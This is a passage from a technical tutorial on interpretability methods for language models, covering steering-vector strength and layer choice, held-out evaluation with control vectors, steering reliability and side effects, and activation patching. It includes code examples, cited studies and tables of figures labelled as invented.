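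The toy model with three tokens shows why. We steer the state (0, 1) towards "Paris" by adding α(1, 0), leaving out normalisation for simplicity. The logits are then 2α for "Paris", 1 + α for "the" and 2 for "Rome".

| α | Paris | the | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 24% | 67% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 87% | 12% | 2% |

As the steering strength increases, the probability of "Paris" keeps rising, that of "Rome" keeps falling, and that of "the" rises and then falls. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens in a simplified language model also rise and then fall, with tokens related to the target peaking later than the others. In an intermediate range of strengths, the topic has changed but the model still has a variety of words to choose from. Above that range, one or a few tokens dominate.

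They also work out what happens at very high strengths in a real transformer. Each later layer normalises its input, so the amount it adds stays bounded while αv keeps growing. After the final normalisation, the vector approaches norm(v), and the output probabilities approach

softmax(W_U norm(v))

This is the logit lens applied to the steering vector. Nearly identical continuations for unrelated prompts are a useful sign that the strength is too high, because the prompt no longer has any influence. Tests on eleven models agreed with the theory, although the strongest predictions were sometimes punctuation marks instead of words related to the target.

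Whether you see the upside-down U depends on what you measure. Taimeskhanov and colleagues asked a language model whether the target concept was present, and this score mostly rose and then levelled off as steering strength increased. Even a text that only repeats "hair" contains the concept. A score that also requires coherent text or a correct answer eventually falls.

### Why advice about layers conflicts

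Many tutorials recommend steering at the middle of the model, and others about four-fifths of the way through. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model Steering* (2025) chose the later point in advance for Gemma 2. Wu and colleagues found a similar point by searching, but Panickssery and colleagues and Hao and colleagues found the largest effects at earlier layers.

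| Model | Layer | Depth | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 13 of 32 | 41% | Answers to multiple-choice questions |
| Llama 2 13B | 14–15 of 40 | 35–38% | Answers to multiple-choice questions |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 of 32 | 47% | Answers to multiple-choice questions |
| Llama 3 70B | 29 of 80 | 36% | Answers to multiple-choice questions |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Varies | About 80% | Probability of words such as "Paris" and "Eiffel" |

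Much of the difference probably comes from how the effect is measured. To change the answer to a multiple-choice question, a vector has to act before the model works out which letter to give. When Panickssery and colleagues added their layer 13 vectors at other layers, the effect dropped steeply at around layer 17. They suggest that the model has already used the relevant information by then. A vector that makes "Paris" more probable can act almost directly on the output, so a late layer works well.

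The choice of layer can also depend on the strength used. Panickssery and colleagues used the same multiplier at every layer, and they acknowledge that this could have skewed their choice, because activations get longer with depth and each layer may need its own strength. On Gemma 2 2B, the strengths that Khan and colleagues had used at layer 20 were instead too high at layer 24 of 26, and broke so much text that they excluded layer 24 from their main analysis.

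The chosen layer also depends on which layers were searched. In their main search, Wu and colleagues tried layers at 40%, 60% and 80% of the model's depth, and 80% worked best for every Qwen3 model. A later layer might work better still, but the search didn't include one. Sometimes researchers choose a layer only for convenience. Soo and colleagues used layer 12 because it was the only one with a published map for their optimised vectors.

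For GPT-2 small, it makes sense to start near layer 5 for tone or style and near layer 9 for a topic or a city, then try the nearby layers.

### Choosing on one set and scoring on another

Layer and strength interact, so searching them together is safest. Wu and colleagues used 24 concepts in 12 matched pairs, such as Paris and Tokyo, and tried three layers with five strengths (c = 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4). They scored the Paris vector by the log-probability of words related to Paris minus that of words related to Tokyo, on neutral prompts such as "My favourite … is". Subtracting the control city's log-probability prevents a vector that merely promotes city names from scoring well.

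They then chose the best of the 15 combinations on three-quarters of the concepts, scored it on the remaining quarter, and repeated this until every concept had been in the test group once. Scoring on separate concepts matters because the highest of many noisy scores is usually inflated by luck. If steering did nothing and the 15 scores were independent noise, the highest would still be about 1.7 standard deviations above zero on average.

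On GPT-2 small, a similar search might go like this:

1. **Choose about a dozen topics or cities** and build a vector for each at every layer you plan to test. Set aside a third of them for the final test.
2. **Try a wide grid**, such as layers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 with c = 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2.
3. **Discard combinations that break the text.** Khan and colleagues reject an output if it has fewer than five tokens, repeats a token more than 15 times in a row, or has an average log-probability below −5 under the unsteered model.
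4. **Choose the combination with the best average score** on the remaining concepts. If it lies at the edge of the grid, extend the grid and search again.
5. **Run that combination once on the concepts you set aside**, next to a random direction at the same c.

If running the full grid takes too long, you can scan the layers coarsely and then tune the strength at the best one. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) does this, scanning a range of strengths at each layer to avoid judging every layer at a single strength. It discards settings at which the model completes fewer than 80% of its tasks.

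Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest setting the quality limit before looking at the target score. You find the strength at which the output clearly breaks down, then search below it for the strongest effect that stays within a fixed increase in loss. In their theory, when the strength is near zero, the increase in loss grows with the square of the strength, so halving a small strength cuts the increase to about a quarter.

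If you care about only one target, such as positive sentiment, you can split the prompts instead of the concepts. The Gemma 2 comparison with the layer fixed in advance used 30% of its language examples to build the vectors, 20% to tune the settings and 50% for testing. Jørgensen and Hansen chose a separate strength for each latent by cross-validation over 20 instructions, because one shared value could be too weak for some latents and too strong for others. On AxBench, their best steering came close to a fine-tuned model but did worse than prompting.

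Testing a vector on new prompts supports a claim only about that vector at the layer and strength tested. To claim that the same layer and strength suit other topics, you need to test them on topics you didn't use to choose them. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026), which includes GPT-2 and Pythia models, follows the same rule by choosing its steering strengths only on development data. A good average can still hide prompts on which the vector does nothing or has the opposite effect, so the final test should keep the score for every prompt.

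## How to measure what steering changed and what it damaged

Steering demonstrations often show one prompt with two continuations, a gloomy one from the unsteered model and a cheerful one from the steered model. Such a pair is easy to find even if the vector does nothing. Suppose 40% of a model's continuations are positive, with or without steering. Each prompt then has a 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%, chance of giving a non-positive unsteered continuation and a positive steered one. Over ten prompts, the chance of at least one such pair is 94%.

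Always taking the most probable token removes randomness from sampling, but you can still report only the prompt that worked. A useful measurement needs many prompts chosen in advance, several control runs, and separate scores for the intended effect and the damage.

### The control runs

Every test prompt should go through the model under the same sampling settings in each of these conditions:

- The unsteered model gives the baseline. If you sample text, run it twice with different random seeds to see how much the scores move by chance.
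- The opposite vector, −d, should lower the score if d raises it. If both raise it, the cause may be the disturbance itself or a flaw in the scoring.
- Random vectors of the same length show what any push of that size does. If your vector were no better than a random one, it would beat all of 20 random vectors only one time in 21.
- A shuffled vector is a stricter control, used by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* They split the training examples at random and take the difference between the two averages. The result reflects ways in which those texts really differ, but not the target property.
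- A plain prompt asks for the same thing in words. GPT-2 small doesn't follow instructions, so for sentiment you could start the text with "A glowing five-star review:" instead.

This code builds the vectors from the sentence pairs used earlier. The steering hook uses whichever vector is assigned to `d` and already gives every direction the same relative strength.

```python
diffs = torch.stack([last(p) - last(n) for p, n in pairs])
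signs = torch.randint(0, 2, (len(diffs), 1), device=diffs.device) * 2 - 1
raw = {"steering": diffs.mean(0), "opposite": -diffs.mean(0),
       "random": torch.randn_like(diffs[0]),
       "shuffled": (signs * diffs).mean(0)}
vectors = {name: x / x.norm() for name, x in raw.items()}
```

The shuffled vector needs a few dozen pairs. With only two, half of all shuffles return the steering vector or its opposite.

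### Scoring the effect and the damage

For questions with two possible answers, Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, uses the gap between their logits:

m(x) = logit(wanted answer) − logit(other answer)

The effect on prompt x is the change in this gap:

Δ(x) = m_steered(x) − m_unsteered(x)

The average Δ gives the size of the effect, and the share of prompts with negative Δ shows how often steering backfires. Computing Δ involves no sampling, so even a small negative value is a real change in the model's output, though it may be too small to matter.

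Scoring open-ended text requires a classifier or a language model as judge. Yang and colleagues cite a check of one such judge, GPT-4o-mini, in which five people each rated 30 steered texts. The correlation was 0.58 between the judge and the people and 0.57 among the people, so the judge was about as good as another person. Agreement was too weak to rely on the score of a single text.

Fluency needs at least two measures. A low log-probability under the unsteered model is a sign of jumbled words, but "hair hair hair" may have a high log-probability because a repeated word is easy to predict. A low share of distinct word pairs reveals the repetition.

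In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered the sentiment, topic, toxicity and readability of summaries. As they increased the steering strength, the models first invented facts that suited the target and only later began repeating themselves. The models invented facts more often when steered for sentiment than for readability. Steered summaries therefore need to be checked for accuracy against the source as well as for fluency.

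To measure damage to an unrelated ability, you need a task the unsteered model can do. GPT-2 small would score close to chance on a school exam, so steering could hardly lower its score. But it chooses the right name in about 95% of sentences like the one about John and Mary, so that score could drop a lot. The next-token loss on ordinary text is a good second measure.

### Prompts that move the wrong way

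In 2024, Daniel Tan and colleagues tested mean-difference vectors on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 14B Chat, using multiple-choice questions about the models' behaviour. According to Braun's summary, the effect varied widely from prompt to prompt, and a substantial share of prompts were "anti-steerable", meaning the vector pushed the answer the wrong way. Part of the cause was a preference for particular answer tokens, such as "A" over "B", which persisted despite balanced training data. Behaviours that were hard to steer in one model tended to be hard to steer in the other.

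Braun repeated the test on 36 of these datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat, building each vector from 250 pairs and testing it on 500 other prompts. Steering had the intended effect on average, but it had the opposite effect on about a third of all prompts, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. If the effects followed a bell curve, a third of them below zero would mean that the average effect was less than half a standard deviation. A positive average therefore doesn't reliably predict the effect on a single prompt.

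Braun tried seven formats for the training prompts, some with instructions or worked examples, and none was clearly better. The resulting vectors for the same behaviour pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, yet they mostly succeeded and failed on the same datasets. This suggests that the behaviour itself limits how well a single vector can work.

### What predicts a reliable vector

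Braun found that agreement among the activation differences in the training pairs predicts how well steering works. Agreement here is the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the steering vector. Datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer prompts that moved in the wrong direction.

A second predictor was how well the positive and negative activations separate along the steering direction, relative to their spread:

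d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √((var₊ + var₋) / 2)

Bas and Novak (2025) seem to contradict this in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*. They built vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, from personality traits to impressions of Marie Curie, and compared each vector's separation with the average trait score of the steered text. The correlation was −0.045 (p = 0.756), so the separation did not help predict the score.

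The results are compatible if size and consistency are different properties. Suppose one behaviour has two training differences, (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and another has (5, 12) and (5, −12).

| | First behaviour | Second behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | (1, 0) | (5, 0) |
| Length | 1 | 5 |
| Average cosine with the vector | 0.995 | 0.38 |

The second vector is five times as long, but the difference within each of its two pairs is mainly in some other direction. It would rank above the first vector by length but below it by agreement.

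Another of Bas and Novak's findings fits this explanation. As they added training examples, the raw difference between positive and negative activations shrank, but steering improved. In the second behaviour above, a single pair gives a vector of length 13. Averaging both pairs gives a vector of length 5, because the parts they don't share cancel out.

But the explanation doesn't settle why Braun's more steerable datasets also tended to have longer raw differences, which is unexpected given Bas and Novak's result. Bas and Novak also describe separation in two ways, as a difference in activations and as a difference in the trait scores of the training examples. The second would not measure the geometry of the activations. And they judged success by the trait score after steering rather than the change from the unsteered model, so a behaviour the model already showed could count as a success.

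Agreement is easy to compute from `diffs`:

```python
mean = diffs.mean(0, keepdim=True)
print(torch.cosine_similarity(diffs, mean).mean())
```

Agreement depends on the number of pairs, since each difference is part of the average. For N differences of equal length, all at right angles to each other, it is 1/√N, which is 0.2 for 25 pairs and 0.06 for 250. Agreement is also a poor way to compare prompt formats. Adding instructions to Braun's training prompts raised it but didn't improve steering. A likely reason is that every pair then contained the same change of instruction, which makes the differences more alike whether or not it helps to steer the model. Agreement is best for comparing behaviours using the same prompt format and number of pairs.

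### From a few models to many

A method can also work on some models and fail on others. *Steering off Course*, published at the ACL conference in 2025, tested three methods that earlier papers had tried on only a few models. Two of them, function vectors and task vectors, are meant to replace worked examples in a prompt. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, while a task vector is an activation copied from a prompt that contains examples.

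The study covered up to 36 models from 14 families, with 11 tasks such as naming antonyms and capital cities. It counted how often a vector recovered at least 90% of the accuracy that the same model reached with five examples in its prompt.

| Method | Model–task combinations that reached 90% |
|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 20% |
| Function vectors, after a search for better settings | 52% |
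| Task vectors | 35% |

These are best-case figures, because each one uses the best layer and settings found for that model and task. They don't carry over directly to mean-difference vectors, which the study didn't test.

The third method was DoLa, which builds on the logit lens. The original paper reported that it raised Llama 7B's score on one measure of truthfulness from 0.41 to 0.64. *Steering off Course* found that this calculation had left out a softmax step, and that the correct figure was 0.52. On the same measure, Llama 3 8B didn't improve and Qwen 2 7B fell from 0.58 to 0.51. A large gain on one model therefore needs to be confirmed by checking the scoring code and testing another model family.

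### Steering against a prompt

Vectors are only worth the trouble if they do something that a prompt can't do as well. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared the two on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts at each of two layers per model. The benchmark's ratings for concept (c), relevance (i) and fluency (f) each run from 0 to 2, and the overall score is their harmonic mean:

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

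Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, so a fluent answer that ignores the instruction gets no credit. For each concept, five of the ten instructions were used to choose the steering strength and the other five to test it.

Prompting ranked first and fine-tuning second. Sparse autoencoder latents did worse than mean-difference vectors, which did worse than a vector trained on examples of the concept. However, the concepts came from automatic labels for the latents, so a latent with a wrong label could steer the model effectively towards something else and still score zero.

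Jørgensen and Hansen tested this possibility in their 2026 reply. They matched latents in Gemma 2 9B to tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches for each forum. The latents for several forums steered about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute. When the researchers steered with random latents and their original labels, the scores were close to those in *AxBench*, so better selection and labelling probably account for much of the gain.

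The reply's title says that sparse autoencoders "can outperform simple baselines", but prompting still outperformed them. The comparison with LoRA gives the latents an advantage, because Jørgensen and Hansen chose topics for which they had found a good latent, while *AxBench* tested LoRA on a fixed list of concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new topics than on the *AxBench* concepts, which suggests that some of the topics were easier. So the reply shows that some latents steer well, but not that you can expect to find one for any concept. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and see its main use in research.

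The gap between the two kinds of vector is larger for language control. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) tests whether steering can make a model answer in a chosen language, using 70 questions in each of 32 languages. Its score combines using the right language with answering the question. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that, on Llama 3.1 8B, the mean difference between raw activations scored 84.5 and a mean difference computed from sparse autoencoder latents scored 42.3.

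That is strong evidence for the raw version as tested, but it doesn't show that the autoencoder caused the whole gap. The raw vector acted at layer 20 and the autoencoder version at layer 25, and these layers were chosen from different sets. Both used a strength of 5, but the same strength setting can move the activations by different amounts.

The effect of steering needs its own score, separate from the quality of the answers. In Bas and Novak's tests, steering slightly beat prompting on personality traits, with trait scores of 90.8 and 87.9 out of 100. It lost on public figures, by 51.4 to 89.1, perhaps because a vector can't supply the facts needed to imitate someone. Across all behaviours, the average relevance of steered answers was only 44, compared with about 80 for prompted ones, and coherence fell from about 88 to 49. The personality scores alone would have made steering look like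 a good substitute for prompting.

In the summarisation study, steering had a stronger effect than prompting on the smallest models. On Llama 3.2 1B, an encouraging prompt raised average sentiment from −0.08 to 0.27, while steering raised it to 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2. But strong steering damaged the quality of the summaries, which prompting barely affected. Braun and colleagues got the best balance by combining a prompt with moderate steering.

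### Eleven side effects on Gemma 2

The widest test of side effects so far is SteerScope, which Yang and colleagues published in October 2026. They ran 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Besides checking whether the concept was present, they measured eleven other properties: relevance, fluency, general knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, instruction following, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, resistance to harmful requests, and refusals of harmless ones. The side-effect score averages the changes in these eleven on a common scale, so a score of 0.10 means an average loss of ten percentage points.

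No activation steering method had a stronger effect than the main prompting method without doing more damage. This result doesn't depend much on how you weigh the side effects. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights, and for more than 99.8% of them no steering method beat the prompt on both effect and damage. When the weights favoured a few side effects, the figure was still 89% for the 2B model and 92% for the 9B model.

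Some results for Gemma 2 2B on English prompts show how the methods differ. Each score runs from 0 to 2, and the figures are changes from the unsteered model's score.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| One fixed instruction | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
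| Mean difference | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

A-PSR is a trained method that steers every layer and adjusts the strength for each token. It had the largest effect of the five, so steering can be the right choice if you need a stronger effect than a prompt gives and can accept the side effects. The mean-difference vector, which beginners usually build first, lost almost as much in fluency as it gained in concept. The prompting method that did best used a much larger language model to write a prompt for each concept.

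All the study's single-layer methods acted at layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the 2B model but only 48% of the way through the 9B model, so the layer may have suited some methods better than others. The average can also hide damage, because an improvement on one test offsets a loss on another. Some weak vectors improved scores on unrelated tests. Reversing those vectors removed or reversed the gains, so the gains depended on the particular direction rather than on just any small disturbance.

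Damage also depends on the test prompts. When Yang and colleagues switched the test prompts from English to four other languages, the mean-difference vector had nearly the same effect on the concept, but fluency loss rose from 0.26 to 0.58. Testing only on prompts like those used to build the vector can make steering look less damaging than it is.

### A sentiment experiment with invented numbers

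The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose you steer GPT-2 small towards positive sentiment, sample 20 continuations for each of ten prompts, and score each full sentence from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive).

| Prompt | Unsteered | Steered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The restaurant was | 0.15 | 0.70 | +0.55 |
| The hotel room was | −0.10 | 0.50 | +0.60 |
| The concert was | 0.20 | 0.65 | +0.45 |
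| The staff were | 0.10 | 0.60 | +0.50 |
| The book was | 0.20 | 0.60 | +0.40 |
| The journey home was | −0.15 | 0.15 | +0.30 |
| The meeting was | 0.05 | 0.10 | +0.05 |
| The film was not | −0.20 | −0.45 | −0.25 |
| The food was never | −0.15 | −0.45 | −0.30 |
| Nobody thought the play was | −0.10 | −0.40 | −0.30 |
| **Average** | **0.00** | **0.20** | **+0.20** |

Few of these prompts changed by close to the average gain of 0.20. Scores rose on seven prompts, by an average of 0.41, and fell on three, by an average of 0.28. The three that fell all contain a negation. The vector may simply make words like "good" more likely, which would make the completion of "The film was not" more negative. A score based only on the next word would have counted that as a success.

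The control runs, also invented, show whether the gain is specific to the vector and what it costs:

| Condition | Average sentiment | Prompts that fell | Distinct word pairs | Loss on ordinary text | Correct names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.00 | – | 92% | 3.30 | 95% |
| Unsteered, second seed | 0.01 | 4 of 10 | 92% | 3.30 | 95% |
| Steering vector | 0.20 | 3 of 10 | 85% | 3.43 | 91% |
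| Opposite vector | −0.17 | 7 of 10 | 86% | 3.41 | 92% |
| Highest-scoring of 20 random vectors | 0.06 | 5 of 10 | 90% | 3.36 | 94% |
| "A glowing five-star review:" | 0.15 | 1 of 10 | 92% | 3.31 | 95% |

The steering vector beats every random vector, and its opposite lowers sentiment, so the effect probably comes from the vector's direction. Scores on four prompts also fell from one unsteered run to the other, so the size of each fall matters as well as the number of falls. If none of those four scores fell by more than 0.05, chance is unlikely to explain falls of 0.25 to 0.30.

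The written opening gives three-quarters of the gain with almost no damage, so it would be the better choice if you only wanted cheerful text. If you wanted to know what the vector does, the results on the negated prompts would be the most interesting. But you would have noticed that pattern only after seeing the scores, and it comes from only three prompts. The next step would be to run 50 new prompts with a negation and 50 new prompts without one, at the same layer and strength.

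## How to plan one study that uses all three methods

A good first question is what separates the prompts a model gets right from those it gets wrong, which you can only study if the model gets some right and some wrong. Two models in a series on arithmetic latents didn't meet this condition. GPT-2 small got none of the simple sums right, while Gemma 2 9B, tested in the third part, *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, got all of them right. A latent's activation couldn't predict success in either model because success never varied.

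The learner then added 222 harder problems, including logarithms and nested operations. On Gemma, the activation of the arithmetic latents now correlated with correct answers in 9 of 12 combinations of layer and wording. GPT-2 still failed too often for a useful test. But when easy and hard problems are mixed, a latent that responds to short sums will correlate with correct answers simply because short sums are easier. The prompts the model answers correctly should therefore look as similar as possible to those it answers incorrectly.

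### Model, dictionary and software

Suppose you want to know why Gemma 2 2B places some landmarks in the right city and others in the wrong one. The prompts all have the same form, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". A pilot with about 100 landmarks will show whether the task is suitable. If the model gets fewer than a fifth right, you can switch to more famous landmarks, or to less famous ones if it gets more than four-fifths right, before trying another model.

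The next step is to check the tools. Gemma Scope has dictionaries for every layer of this model. The lens needs city names that are single tokens. Gemma 2 caps its final logits, so a lens that leaves out the cap won't match the model's real output at the last layer.

You can use TransformerLens, SAELens and Neuronpedia as before. For a model that doesn't fit on your machine, the nnsight library can send the experiment to the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared service that hosts large models. PatchLens, a browser tool that Lincroft and colleagues built on the same service, lets people run the lens and copy activations between prompts without writing code.

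### Four claims

"The model uses a Paris feature" can mean several things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the city is present at this layer | The lens or a probe finds it on held-out prompts | Whether any later layer reads it |
| The label "Paris" fits this latent | The latent is active on new Paris texts and inactive on similar texts about other places | Whether the latent affects the answer |
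| Editing the latent changes the answer | Ablation or steering has more effect than control edits | Whether the model normally gets its answer this way |
| The unmodified model uses this route | Natural differences in the latent carry the effect, and tests of other routes don't explain it | Whether the same holds for other prompts |

A study can support the third claim without supporting the second, for example if a badly labelled latent still changes the answer. The fourth claim is the hardest to support, and none of the three methods is enough for it.

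### One study in order

Before starting, you split the landmarks in half. You use the first half to choose the layer and the latents, and the second half to test them. For each step, you write down what you expect and what result would prove you wrong.

1. **Find a layer with the lens.** Follow the rank of the right city at the last position, next to the rank of a control city. You might predict that the right city enters the top ten by layer 16 on most landmarks the model gets right. If the control city rises just as much, the lens is only showing that the answer is a city.
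2. **Find latents at that layer.** Include a few earlier layers, since the model may have worked out the answer before the lens could read it. Suppose one latent is active on the Paris landmarks. You predict that it will be active on new Paris landmarks but not on Tokyo Tower or the Tower of London. If it is active on those two, it probably responds to towers.
3. **Ablate the latent.** Use an error-preserving edit, as before. The prediction is that Paris's lead over Rome will fall on Paris prompts, and by more than when you subtract a random direction of the same length. An equal fall would refute it.
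4. **Steer with the latent.** Add its direction to prompts about Rome, in the amount it naturally has on Paris prompts. The logit for "Paris" should rise relative to those for "Rome" and "Berlin". If "Berlin" rises as much as "Paris", the direction promotes cities in general.

The same steps apply to the landmarks the model gets wrong. If the right city never becomes readable, that suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model didn't retrieve it. If it becomes readable but another city ends up ranked higher, you would look for the later components that favour the other city.

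The study plan should specify whether success means a new answer or just a smaller lead for the original one. In the learner's ablations, the model's confidence changed much more easily than its answers. Some ablations changed many answers, up to about 58% on German prompts in GPT-2, but ablations on formal English changed almost none in either model.

### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another and measures how the output changes. Unlike steering with a fixed vector, it uses a value that the model itself produced on a real prompt. The following code copies either the whole vector at the last position or only one latent's share of it:

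```python
site = "blocks.16.hook_resid_post"       # must match the dictionary
_, source = model.run_with_cache("The Eiffel Tower is in the city of")
new = source[site][:, -1]

def whole(h, hook):
    h[:, -1] = new
    return h

def one_latent(h, hook):
    change = sae.encode(new)[:, i] - sae.encode(h[:, -1])[:, i]
    h[:, -1] += change[:, None] * sae.W_dec[i]
    return h

logits = model.run_with_hooks("The Colosseum is in the city of",
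                              fwd_hooks=[(site, whole)])
```

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, score a patch by how much of the difference between the two runs it restores:

restored = (patched − target) / (source − target)

Here each term is a gap between logits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit for Paris is 4 above the logit for Rome in the source run and 6 below it in the target run. If copying the whole vector puts Paris 2 above Rome, the patch restores (2 + 6) / (4 + 6), or 80%. If copying only the latent's share leaves Paris 5 below Rome, it restores (−5 + 6) / (4 + 6), or 10%. The latent then accounts for about an eighth of the effect of copying the whole vector at that position and layer.

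The result of activation patching depends on what differs between the prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of replacing "Angela Merkel" with "Joe Biden" in the prompt "Angela Merkel is the leader of". This can reveal components that distinguish the two people, but not ones that detect that the answer is a country, because both prompts call for a country. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the metric and the method of altering the prompt can also change the conclusions.

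You should patch in both directions. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish between copying from a prompt that produces the behaviour into one that doesn't, which they call denoising, and the reverse, which they call noising. Denoising tests whether a component is enough to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether the behaviour depends on it. The results can be opposites, as two components A and B show:

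| How the model combines A and B | Denoising A alone | Noising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| It needs both | No effect | Breaks the behaviour |
| Either is enough | Restores the behaviour | No effect |

Successful denoising is easy to overinterpret. A late activation already contains the results of every earlier step, so copying it can restore the answer even if the important computation happened ten layers earlier. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that a successful patch doesn't rule out other components that would work just as well.

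### An edit that works through a dormant pathway

Copying only part of an activation can also change the answer by a route the model wasn't using. Lamsiyah and colleagues' three-number example of a misleading edit, described earlier, is based on work by Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Their own toy network takes a number x, computes the hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs

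0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

The first value varies with the input but is never used. The second is dormant, meaning that it is always zero, but the output would change if it weren't. Only the third carries x to the output.

Suppose we then run the network on 1 and patch in its activation for 5, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0). The activations differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of that difference along (1, 1, 0) is (2, 2, 0). Adding this part to (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, the same as if the input had been 5. As in the earlier example, the third value hasn't changed, and the whole effect comes through the dormant second value.

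Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small, on sentences like the one about John and Mary. Heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on information about which name to avoid, and heads in later layers use it to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them but normally contributes little. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in the MLP's 3,072 hidden values and another in the residual stream after layer 8, each to change the answer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one. At 100% the names are level, and above that the wrong name leads.

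| What they copied | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The trained direction without its unread part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Copying one direction in the MLP nearly halved the lead, while copying everything there slightly increased it. Removing the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix ignores also eliminated most of the direction's effect. That matrix turns 3,072 values into 768, so it ignores at least 2,304 dimensions, which leaves plenty of room for such directions. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

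The residual-stream direction passed the same tests. Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is less prone to this problem because everything the model adds at a position goes through it. (For the "unread part" there, they considered only the three heads that matter most for this task.)

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as facts about how networks represent things. They also note that the MLP patch changed the actual answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they see as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues consider a 46.7% fall large for one component, since several components usually contribute to the same signal.

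Wu and colleagues' main technical objection is that removing the unread part can also reject a correct direction. In the toy network, this turns the third value's direction, (0, 0, 1), into (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8. The effect is small only because the vector is now shorter than 1, and rescaling it to length 1 gives an output of 5 again. Treating (1, 1, 0) the same way also gives 5, because the toy network's output depends on just one direction. The toy network is therefore too simple for this test to distinguish these two directions, but that isn't a reason to distrust the GPT-2 result.

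Both sides agree that the patch changes the output. The route the edit takes through the model matters if you want to explain how the model produced "Mary", but it may not matter if you only want to control the model.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) recommend comparing any trained edit with a patch of the whole activation at the same place. In one of their examples, Qwen2.5-0.5B judges a film review. Patching the whole activation at the word "cherished" in layer 10 produced 10% of the difference between the two runs, while a trained direction there produced 86%. Most of the trained direction's effect disappeared when they kept the later attention patterns fixed, so it worked mainly by changing what later heads attended to.

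This comparison detects effects that are too large, but it can miss effects of the right size that are produced by the wrong route. For example, the toy network outputs 5 under both the misleading patch and the whole patch. Also, Tanyel and Ayvaz tested patching, not steering.

A sparse autoencoder isn't trained to change the answer, so its latents are less likely to act through a dormant pathway. But that risk returns if you try thousands of latents and keep the one with the largest effect. Strong steering can also push the activation to values that no text produces, so for the fourth claim it is better to edit a latent within its natural range.

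### A backup that hides a component

The opposite error is to dismiss a component because removing it changes little. Suppose a head adds 2 to the right answer's lead, but ablating it lowers the lead by only 0.6 because another head makes up the other 1.4. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that removing one attention layer made another contribute more, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite it for a figure of about 70% compensation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the compensation to be imperfect and noisy.

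Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this comes from heads that were already opposing the ablated one, rather than from backups switching on. On their account, the second head was already subtracting 1.4 from the lead in the normal run. Ablating the first head removes its 2 and leaves the second head nothing to oppose, so the 1.4 subtraction disappears too and the lead again falls by 0.6. One head in GPT-2 small, for example, suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict, so it has less to suppress if an earlier component no longer promotes that token.

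A study can distinguish these explanations by measuring what the second head contributes before the ablation, and then weakening the first head gradually. A backup would contribute little at first, while a counterweight's contribution would already be negative and would shrink in proportion to the first head's. Ahmad and colleagues found this proportional pattern in seven of the ten GPT-2 heads they could test on the name task, and all seven were counterweights. This is good evidence for those heads, but it doesn't show that every backup works this way.

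If direct logit attribution assigns a component a large contribution but ablating it has little effect, the study should check whether other components are compensating before concluding that it is unimportant. Denoising can reveal a component that has a backup, as can ablating the component and its backup together. The same applies to latents that share a feature.

### When the methods disagree

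| Result | Possible explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The lens shows nothing, but patching works | The information is there in a form the lens can't decode | Another lens, or a probe |
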